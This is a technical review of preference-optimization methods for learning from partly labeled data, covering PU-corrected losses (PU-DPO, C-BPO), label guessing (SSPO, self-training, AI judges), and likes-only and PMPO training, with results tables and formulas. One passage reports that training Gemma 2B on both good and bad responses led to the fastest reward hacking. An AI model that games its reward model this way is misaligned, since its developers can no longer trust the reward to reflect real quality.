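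Dr-DPO does not assume a flip rate. It gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, on the theory that wrong labels are the hardest to fit. Kobayashi and colleagues explain that this fails if the model cannot already distinguish right preferences from wrong ones, and that Dr-DPO has no information about how many omissions are wrong. One-sided errors may even cause Dr-DPO to give correct labels less weight. As the model learns to omit a finding, the unreported cases become easy to fit and the reported ones hard, so Dr-DPO would reduce the weight of the reported cases. This would explain why its sensitivity for fluid fell to 63%, ten points below that of naive DPO.

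### Results on real reports

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained three models on real reports from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital. They defined seven subtypes, such as "small left-sided fluid" or "mild cardiomegaly", and estimated a separate prior for each with BBE. On CheXpert, the estimated share of hidden cases among images without a mention ranged from 9% to 17%.

The main tests covered more than 40,000 reports from each dataset. The table gives the results for cardiomegaly, atelectasis (partial lung collapse) and fluid combined, with sensitivity first and specificity second:

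| Model and dataset | Original model | Naive DPO | PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad, CheXpert | 73% / 89% | 77% / 85% | 79% / 82% |
| MedGemma, CheXpert | 82% / 87% | 83% / 85% | 85% / 84% |
| NV-Reason, CheXpert | 85% / 75% | 83% / 78% | 85% / 77% |
| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | 68% / 94% | 77% / 91% | 83% / 89% |
| MedGemma, MIMIC-CXR | 83% / 88% | 86% / 86% | 87% / 86% |
| NV-Reason, MIMIC-CXR | 87% / 80% | 88% / 82% | 89% / 82% |

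Ordinary fine-tuning on the hospital reports lowered sensitivity in all six cases, for example from 85% to 65% for NV-Reason on CheXpert. This fits the concern that models copy omissions in the reports. PU-DPO had a higher F-score than naive DPO in 17 of 18 comparisons of single findings and tied in the other, but the average gain was only 1.7 points.

Part of that gain comes from the models mentioning findings more readily. Specificity fell below that of the original LLaVA-Rad and MedGemma models on both datasets. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that their priors may have been too high or that the original models were already tuned for high specificity. The training batches may also contribute, because half of every batch consisted of reported cases, although a typical subtype appears in only 1% to 5% of reports. If a tenth of the other half are hidden cases, the model trains as if 55%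 of all images showed the finding.

These large tests used only images whose reports state whether the finding is present, so they do not show whether PU-DPO recovers findings that the reports omitted. The set of 500 images can show this because five radiologists labeled it independently. Over all three findings, PU-DPO recovered more omitted cases than naive DPO did, with the clearest gains for atelectasis. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to establish with statistical certainty that the improvement is consistent.

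For cardiomegaly, the correction recovered no more omitted cases than naive DPO, probably because doctors do not omit it at random. Kobayashi and colleagues compared MedGemma's image-encoder representations of reported and omitted cases, which should look alike if labeling is random. The two groups differed significantly for cardiomegaly (p = 0.016) but not for atelectasis (p = 0.98) or fluid (p = 0.94). The fluid result is weak evidence of random labeling because there were only 20 omitted cases. PU-DPO did raise the F-score for cardiomegaly in five of the six large tests, where every positive case had been mentioned in a report. It seems to have learned to find more of the kind of enlarged heart that doctors report, but not the kind they leave out. A constant-propensity correction would likewise do little for valid refusals in a chatbot log.

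### Should the prior be too low or too high?

The paper gives conflicting advice about the prior. Its main text recommends a low estimate as the safe choice, although this may give up some of the benefit. Its appendix says that a slightly high estimate is better. The appendix relies on the test with fluid around the lungs and 20% of the mentions deleted:

| | F-score | Sensitivity | Specificity |
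|---|---|---|---|
| Naive DPO | 80% | 69% | 96% |
| PU-DPO, prior 0.4 | 79% | 69% | 96% |
| PU-DPO, prior 0.5 (correct) | 84% | 76% | 95% |
| PU-DPO, prior 0.6 | 86% | 81% | 93% |

The choice of prior depends on which error is worse. A higher prior makes the model mention the finding more often, so it misses fewer cases but invents more. The F-score improved here because the model's main weakness was missing cases. A developer who worries more about invented findings would prefer the lower value.

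The result for a prior of 0.4 is expected because the PU risk is identical to naive negative labeling when the prior equals the labeled share, and 40% of the images had a report that mentioned fluid after the deletions. At a prior of zero, the reported cases no longer push the model toward mentioning fluid, and every image pushes it toward omission. This contradicts the paper's claim that the loss becomes ordinary DPO as the prior approaches zero. A low estimate of the prior is therefore safe only if it is at least the labeled share.

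### Other users' writing as the unlabeled pool

Ma and colleagues apply a PU correction to a different problem, teaching a model to write like a particular person. The user's past texts are the liked examples, and other users' texts are the unlabeled pool. Labeling the other users' texts as bad would teach the model to avoid what they have in common with the user's own, such as the qualities of a competent abstract.

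Their method, C-BPO, starts from the BCO loss, with δ again as the point that separates high implicit rewards from low ones. Here h is the share of the pool that the method treats as acceptable to the target user:

L = E_user[−log σ(r_θ(x) − δ)] + (1/(1 − h)) · max{0, E_others[−log σ(δ − r_θ(x))] − h · E_user[−log σ(δ − r_θ(x))]}.

The maximum contains the estimated loss on texts that do not suit the user. Dividing the maximum by 1 − h gives suitable and unsuitable texts equal total weight, whatever their shares in the pool. C-BPO also keeps one moving average of the implicit rewards for the user's texts and another for the others' texts. It sets δ halfway between the two averages so that the larger group does not shift δ toward its own average.

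Ma and colleagues estimate h by adapting Elkan and Noto's method. They train a classifier to tell the user's texts from other people's, then divide its average output on other people's texts by its average output on the user's held-out texts.

They tested C-BPO on five writing tasks with a version of Mistral-7B that they had already trained on each task. The score is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a generated text shares with what the user really wrote:

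| | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO, others' texts as bad | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO, others' texts as bad | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| CoPE | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

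KTO and BCO did worse than fine-tuning on all five tasks, so counting the other users' texts as bad was worse than leaving them out. With the correction, the same kind of data helped. C-BPO had a smaller lead, between 0.006 and 0.020, over CoPE, which uses DPO with generated texts as the rejected answers. ROUGE-1 measures imitation, so these scores do not show whether the users would have preferred the texts.

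In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues varied how much the users had in common. They converted all texts to vectors and built three pools: the texts closest to the target user's, the texts furthest away, and a random selection. KTO and BCO did much worse with the closest texts than with random ones, and did not beat fine-tuning even with the most distant texts. C-BPO beat fine-tuning with all three pools, and by the most with the distant texts. The best value of h was higher for the close texts and lower for the distant ones, as the theory predicts.

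When less than half of the target user's history was available, C-BPO did worse with 1.5 texts by other people for each of the user's own than with equal numbers of the two.

### Is the pool really a mixture?

The subtraction in C-BPO is exact only if a share h of the pool comes from the same distribution as the target user's texts. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the target user wrote none of the texts in the pool, but argue that the assumption holds for features rather than whole texts, since every text combines shared features with personal ones.

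The log of 10,000 responses mixes unrated responses that are entirely good with others that are entirely bad, whereas each text by another user in the personalization data is only partly suitable. The PU formula also requires the pool to contain each kind of text at least h times as often as the user writes it. If the user has a phrase that nobody else uses, which is the kind of phrase personalization is meant to capture, the largest h that meets this condition is zero.

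C-BPO may therefore work for a simpler reason. The same identity that simplified PU-DPO applies here. With k = h/(1 − h), and as long as the floor is not active, the user's own texts contribute

(1 − k) · E_user[−log σ(r_θ(x) − δ)] − k · E_user[r_θ(x) − δ].

The implicit reward r_θ(x) is β log p_θ(x) minus a term that does not change during training. For a given δ, the second part is thus ordinary fine-tuning on the user's texts, with a weight that grows with h. BCO stops reinforcing a text once its reward is well above δ, but the second part keeps reinforcing it however high the reward gets. The correction may help mainly because it adds fine-tuning to BCO, and that benefit does not depend on the mixture assumption. Ma and colleagues compared C-BPO with BCO and with fine-tuning, but not with a combination of the two, so their results do not show whether the added fine-tuning explains the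 benefit.

### The missing test on chat responses

Neither PU-DPO nor C-BPO has been tested on unrated chat responses. Kobayashi's unlabeled examples are findings missing from medical reports, and Ma's are texts written by other people. Ma and colleagues list dialogue among the areas that still need study. There appears to be no published test of a PU-corrected preference optimization loss on a real chat log.

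Two studies come close to using unrated responses as unlabeled data in preference optimization. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on real chatbot responses, counting all those without reactions as zeros. Wang and colleagues corrected for missing feedback on chat data, but they simulated the feedback. They also trained reward models, which supplied the rewards for GRPO.

PU-DPO would be hard to apply to whole chat responses because two answers can both be good or both be bad, and then neither order is correct. With X-rays, exactly one of the two reports is right, since the image either shows a finding or does not. The method fits narrower questions better, such as whether an answer should include a safety warning, if users sometimes mark a warning as useful but never mark one as missing.

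C-BPO's loss is easier to transfer, and its mixture assumption fits a chat log better than it fits personalization, because the unrated responses include good ones from the same policy that wrote the liked ones. In the log of 10,000, the developer would replace the user's texts with the liked responses and the others' texts with the unrated ones, and set h to 0.574. The factor 1/(1 − h) is then 2.35. If 90% of the unrated responses were good, the factor would be 10, and small errors in h or in the averages would have a large effect. The loss would still assume random labeling, so good plain responses would remain at a disadvantage unless the developer weighted each like by its propensity.

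## Is it better to guess the missing labels or leave the responses out?

Corrected losses such as PU-DPO and C-BPO need an estimate of how many unrated responses are good. A developer can avoid the correction by guessing a label for each unrated response or by leaving those responses out of training.

### Guessing with a reward threshold

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, combine a small set of comparisons with a large pool of single responses that nobody compared with anything. In their method, SSPO, the reward of a response is its average log-probability per token under the policy, multiplied by a constant. Each training step works as follows:

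1. The algorithm computes rewards for a batch of compared pairs and a batch of pool responses.
2. It smooths the winners' rewards into one curve and the losers' rewards into another.
3. It finds the threshold δ that would mislabel the fewest responses, and averages it with earlier thresholds.
4. It labels a pool response good if its reward is above δ and bad otherwise.
5. It updates the policy on the pairs and the guessed labels together.

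With π as the assumed share of winning responses in the pool, the threshold in step 3 minimizes

R(δ) = π · P(winner scores below δ) + (1 − π) · P(loser scores above δ).

The loss on a pool response is −π log σ(r − δ) if its guessed label is good, and −(1 − π) log σ(δ − r) if the guessed label is bad. The full loss is γ times the loss on the pairs plus (1 − γ) times the loss on the guesses. The weight γ starts at 1 and decays exponentially to the pairs' share of the data, so the guesses have little weight until the policy has learned from real comparisons.

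Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold exists that separates all the winners in the compared pairs from all the losers with high probability. The theorem assumes that rewards are independent draws, that extreme rewards are as rare as under a bell curve, and that winners have the higher average. It also requires a wide gap. With n pairs, averages μ_w and μ_l and spreads σ_w and σ_l, the threshold is δ = μ_l + t₁ = μ_w − t₂, where

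n · [exp(−t₁²/2σ_l²) + exp(−t₂²/2σ_w²)] ≤ α,

and the separation holds with probability at least 1 − α. For 611 pairs, equal spreads and α = 5%, the two averages must be about nine spreads apart. If rewards follow bell curves and the model orders 75% of random winner-loser pairs correctly, the averages are only about one spread apart, and the best threshold mislabels 32% of responses. The theorem also covers only the compared responses, not the pool. Lee and colleagues call it a conceptual foundation for the case where the model has already learned a sufficient margin.

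*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses two prompts to illustrate another weakness of a single threshold. A reward model scores the answers to one prompt 101 and 100, and the answers to the other 1 and 0. It orders both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 50 labels both answers to the first prompt good and both answers to the second bad. Training on comparisons does not prevent this, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair.

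Xu and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair toward zero, which turns both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. This makes scores more comparable, but it treats all pairs as equally good overall. Even if both answers to a prompt are excellent, the penalty pushes the losing answer's score below zero.

### How much did the guesses add?

Lee and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 1% (611 pairs) or 10% (6,113 pairs) of UltraFeedback, with a pool of 20,786 unlabeled responses from UltraChat. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to general requests. SimPO is a version of DPO that uses the same reward as SSPO. In SPA, the policy writes new responses and labels them itself.

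| Treatment of the pool | 1% of the pairs | 10% of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Left out (DPO) | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| Left out (SimPO) | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| Replaced by self-labeled responses (SPA) | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| All counted as good (DPO plus fine-tuning) | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| All counted as good (SimPO plus fine-tuning) | 25.1% | 27.3% |
| Labels guessed (SSPO) | 26.7% | 30.0% |

When scores were adjusted for length, SSPO with 1% of the pairs beat every main baseline with 10%. Without the adjustment, it scored 18.1%, slightly below SPA's 18.7% with 10%. With Llama-3-8B, SSPO scored about 15% with 1% of the pairs, while KTO scored 16.7% with 10%.

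Most of the gain came from the extra responses rather than from guessing their labels. Counting every pool response as good raised DPO's score from 17.0% to 26.5%, and SSPO scored only 0.2 points more. SimPO with fine-tuning is the closer comparison, and SSPO beat it by 1.6 points. Most of the pool was probably good, since UltraChat came from OpenAI's models. Counting everything as good would be riskier in the log of 10,000 responses, where 42.6% of the unrated ones are bad.

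The measured gap between leaving the pool out and using it may also be exaggerated. DPO trained for only about ten steps, with 611 pairs in batches of 64, and used a twentieth of SSPO's learning rate, so it may have barely changed the starting model.

### Self-training and AI judges

An earlier method, from He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, trains a reward model on labeled comparisons and then has it label new pairs. It keeps the pairs on which the model is at least 80% confident, retrains the model on everything and repeats the cycle. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better response:

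| | Labeled pairs only | With guesses, after three rounds | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, a quarter of the labels | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, a sixteenth of the labels | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Guessing the missing labels clearly beat leaving the pairs out, closing 76% of the gap to full labels for the smaller model and 88% for the larger one. The conditions favored guessing because the labeled and unlabeled pairs came from the same datasets.

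Newer reward models also learn from unlabeled data. *GRAM* (2025) trains on it without supervision before using labeled comparisons, and *GRAM-R2* (2025) uses self-training to teach a reward model to give reasons along with its labels. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes a broader shift toward self-training to rely less on human annotation.

A separate AI judge can supply the labels instead, but the results depend heavily on human guidance. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, many with unreliable labels, and tested ways to clean them. Filtering a sample with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the AI judges similar human-labeled pairs as examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using the judges without them.

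The quality of the human annotation also mattered. In another test, the score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each case, search engines and AI assistants.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) describes a simple linear classifier, trained on a language model's internal activations, for labeling preferences that an AI judge may not share. The classifier learns from 500 labeled pairs and then labels up to 50,000 others for preference optimization. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons, it was right 57% to 62% of the time, while people agree with each other about 63% of the time. Language models asked to judge the same pairs, including one with 14 billion parameters, did no better than chance. That 14-billion-parameter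 model was right 90% of the time on another dataset, so a judge that works well for one kind of preference can fail on another.

Galatolo and Beloucif also compared guessing with leaving out, using the same 500 human labels. One version of each model trained with DPO on the 500 labeled pairs alone, and the other on pairs that the classifier had labeled. An AI judge then compared their answers:

| Model, smallest first | Ties | 500 human labels win | Guessed labels win |
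|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.0% | 30.4% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.8% | 30.4% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5% | 30.2% | 41.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.4% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.4% | 28.6% | 47.0% |

Guessing the missing labels worked better than leaving the responses out for four of the five models, though only slightly for Gemma. When the researchers gave direct training 2,500 human labels, it worked better for all five than training on 50,000 guessed labels, about 60% of which were right.

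### How a wrong guess confirms itself

Suppose SSPO gives a good response a reward just below the threshold. It labels the response bad, and training then lowers the response's probability. Because the reward is that probability on a logarithmic scale, the reward falls further below the threshold, and the response will probably get the same wrong label next time.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a small language model was trained on competition mathematics using its own most common answer to each problem as the label. Almost all of these labels were wrong. During training, the share of answers that matched the most common one rose to nearly 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

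Confidence filters address part of the problem. SSPO's loss pushes on each response in proportion to σ(−|r − δ|), so the push is strongest when r is at the threshold δ, where the guesses are least reliable. (The paper's text describes the opposite, but its gradient formula agrees with this.) Xu and colleagues instead use only the labeled comparisons to convert each score into a probability, then discard pool responses in the uncertain middle range. They also restart the reward model from random values each round, so earlier errors do not carry over directly.

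On comparisons by real chatbot users, the PerSPL reward model picked the preferred response 83.0% of the time, compared with 81.3% for a model with the same architecture that did not use the pool. PerSPL also adds the penalty on pair averages, so the guessed labels may not account for the whole difference.

A filter cannot remove errors that the model makes with confidence. In the log where users like good warm responses with probability 0.18 and good plain ones with probability 0.02, a reward model trained with naive negative labeling gives a score of 2% to a plain response that is certain to be good. The model is 98% confident that this response is bad, so the wrong label passes an 80% filter.

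Soft labels express uncertainty as a probability instead of a yes or no. They help only if they contain information the model lacks. The gradient of the yes/no loss is the model's prediction, σ(r), minus the label, so a soft label equal to that prediction has no effect.

Label smoothing is a simpler version that treats every guess as wrong with a fixed probability ε. With z as the difference between the two implicit rewards, the DPO loss becomes

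−(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z).

This loss is lowest when σ(z) = 1 − ε, so training stops widening the gap at that point. In Galatolo and Beloucif's test with the smallest model, DPO on guessed labels won or tied 37% of comparisons against DPO on 50,000 original labels. Setting ε to 0.4 raised the share to 67%, mostly by producing more ties.

### Correcting the guesses with human ratings

Fresh human ratings can correct shared errors that the model cannot detect by itself. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, describe a correction that requires people and an AI judge to label the same random sample. Let H be the average loss on the sample with human labels, A_s the loss on the same sample with AI labels, and A_p the loss on the unrated pool with AI labels. The corrected loss is

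L = H + λ(A_p − A_s).

If the sample and the pool come from the same distribution, A_p and A_s are equal on average, so the judge's bias cancels for any λ. The same formula also estimates the share of good responses. Suppose raters approve 57% of the sample, and the judge approves 72% of the sample and 70% of the pool. With λ = 1, the estimate for the pool is 57 + 70 − 72 = 55%.

The disadvantage is noise. Unless the AI labels are perfectly correlated with the human ones, adding more of them cannot reduce the variance below a limit set by the number of human ratings. Frankel and colleagues therefore apply only part of the bias correction when the judge is accurate. For a very large pool, the best fraction to apply is

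a = B²/(B² + V),

where B is the judge's bias and V is the lowest variance that an unbiased estimate can reach. If the unbiased estimate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, a bias of 15 points calls for 95% of the correction and a bias of 1 point for only 8%. Frankel and colleagues apply the same principle to the gradients in each training step and estimate the bias as training proceeds. They report better results than earlier semi-supervised methods when human labels are scarce.

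A developer can also choose which guesses to have people check. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) finds that wrong guesses are the main cause of collapse when a model trains on its own labels. Its method gets true labels where they would change the training signal the most. The model still improved strongly when the researchers discarded the remaining guesses and trained only on these labels. Leaving out most of the data can therefore be a good option if the responses to label are chosen carefully. But ratings chosen this way are not a random sample, so they cannot also serve as an unbiased audit.

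### Training on the likes alone

The simplest way to leave out unrated responses is to fine-tune the policy on the liked ones, with the loss

L = −E_liked[log p_θ(x)].

Unlike a yes/no reward model, a policy can learn from likes alone, because its probabilities across all possible responses must add up to 1. Raising the probability of liked responses lowers the total probability of the others.

With enough data, the fine-tuned policy produces each response with probability proportional to p_ref(x) · s(x), where s(x) is the chance of a like. Naive negative labeling with β = 1 leads to p_ref(x) · s(x)/(1 − s(x)). When likes are rare, 1 − s(x) is close to 1, so leaving out the unrated responses has nearly the same effect as labeling them negative. In the log of 10,000, fine-tuning raises the probability of a response that is 99% likely to be good, relative to one that is 90% likely to be good,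 by a factor of 1.10. The factor is 1.11 under naive negative labeling and 11 with correct log-odds.

The evidence on using only positive examples is mixed. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that fine-tuning only on correct answers matched or beat more complicated methods, including repeated rounds of DPO. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a model's wrong answers with negative weights consistently helped on mathematics. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that during one critical phase of training, an additional negative example improved accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one. However, the negative examples in these studies were answers known to be wrong rather than unrated answers.

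Positive examples also have to be good in themselves. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) fine-tuned two models on only the winning responses in UltraFeedback. Their AlpacaEval win rates were below 3%, compared with about 5% to 17% for DPO on the full pairs. The paper's explanation is that UltraFeedback's winners are not good enough to imitate, since a response can win a comparison just by being less bad than the other. Liked responses are therefore safer to imitate than comparison winners.

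### Learning from positive feedback, negative feedback or both

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, extend fine-tuning to products that also collect complaints. Their method, PMPO, maximizes

J = α · E_good[log p_θ(x)] − (1 − α) · E_bad[log p_θ(x)] − β · KL(p_ref, p_θ).

The averages cover only responses with feedback. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning on the good responses. Setting α to 0 trains only on the bad responses, and the KL term, which penalizes drift from the reference model, is then essential.

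The KL term comes from a subtraction like the one in PU learning, with the roles of good and bad reversed. The ideal policy generates responses in proportion to p_ref(x) · P(good | x). Since P(good | x) = 1 − P(bad | x), this product is the reference model's full distribution minus the portion that is bad. Up to a constant, the KL term is the contribution from the full distribution.

Suppose 40% of the reference model's responses are clearly bad, the other 60% are clearly good, and the bad ratings are a random sample of the bad responses. With α = 0, the total weight is 0.6β on good responses and 0.4β − 1 on bad ones. At β = 5 these weights are 3 and 1, so the share of good responses rises from 60% to 75%. At β = 2.5 the weight on bad responses is zero and the policy stops producing them. Below 2.5 the weight is negative, and the objective can grow without limit as the probability of bad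 responses approaches zero. In the experiments, training on negative feedback alone also became unstable when β was too small, while training on positive feedback alone was insensitive to β.

A robot-stacking experiment tested the different kinds of feedback. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had 140,000 stored attempts and labeled actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad, using a value function trained on all the data. These are the average rewards:

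| Training data | Reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all attempts | 24 |
| Good actions only | 27 |
| Good actions, plus imitation of all attempts | 26 |
| Bad actions, plus imitation of all attempts | 77 |
| Good and bad actions, plus imitation of all attempts | 93 |

Training on only the good actions hardly helped, because there were too few of them. The unlabeled attempts became useful once training also pushed the policy away from known bad actions. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong.

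They also trained Gemma 2B on 500,000 prompts. A reward model ranked four responses to each prompt, and they counted the top two as good and the bottom two as bad. Training on both good and bad responses led to faster learning than training on either alone, but also to the fastest reward hacking. The reward model labeled every response, so the experiment did not test what happens when ratings are missing.

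### Leaving responses out keeps the bias

If the rated responses are unrepresentative, leaving out the unrated ones does not help. In the log with warm and plain responses, half of the good responses are plain, but only 60 of the 600 likes are on plain ones. A policy that learns perfectly from these likes writes plain responses only 10% of the time. Training with DPO at β = 1 and treating unrated responses as rejected gives almost the same result, with 8.5% plain responses.

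The bias grows if the developer repeats the process. If users like each kind of response at the same rate as before, liked warm responses outnumber liked plain ones by 0.9 × 0.18 to 0.1 × 0.02, or 81 to 1. After a second round of fine-tuning, only 1.2% of responses are plain.

Weighting each like by 1/e(x) restores the balance. The 540 likes on warm responses then represent 3,000 good responses, and so do the 60 likes on plain ones. Without the weights, collecting more likes only makes the policy's estimate of the wrong mixture more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues similarly that reward models trained on comparisons tolerate random errors but learn systematic ones. In its example, a bias shifts a preference from 50% to 53%. With β = 0.1, the best policy for the biased reward would choose the favored response 77% of the time.

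### What each option needs

The options require different information:

| Option | Known bad or losing responses | Class prior | Propensities, if labeling is uneven | Trustworthy judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PU-corrected loss | No | Yes, unless propensities are known | Yes | No |
| Guesses from a reward threshold (SSPO) | Yes | A rough value | Yes, for the comparisons | No, but the policy's own rewards must separate good from bad |
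| Labels from an AI judge | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI labels corrected by people | A random sample with human ratings | No | No | No, but a better judge reduces noise |
| Fine-tuning on likes | No | No | Yes | No |
| PMPO with both kinds of feedback | Yes | No | Yes, for both kinds | No |

A rough prior was enough for SSPO in Lee and colleagues' test. With 10% of the pairs, priors from 0.1 to 0.9 gave win rates between 25.6% and 30.0%. The pool's quality may partly explain this, since counting the whole pool as good also worked well.

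SSPO cannot run as written on a log of likes, because its threshold depends on the rewards of losing responses and the log contains none. The developer could recover the missing part by subtraction. If the likes are a random sample of the good responses and the pool is the whole log, then

R(δ) = π · (share of likes below δ) + (share of pool above δ) − π · (share of likes above δ).

This is the PU risk of a classifier that accepts every response above δ, so guessing labels from likes requires the class prior, just as a corrected loss does. None of the comparisons between guessing the missing labels and leaving the responses out included a PU-corrected loss, so they do not show which of the three methods works best on the same chat data.
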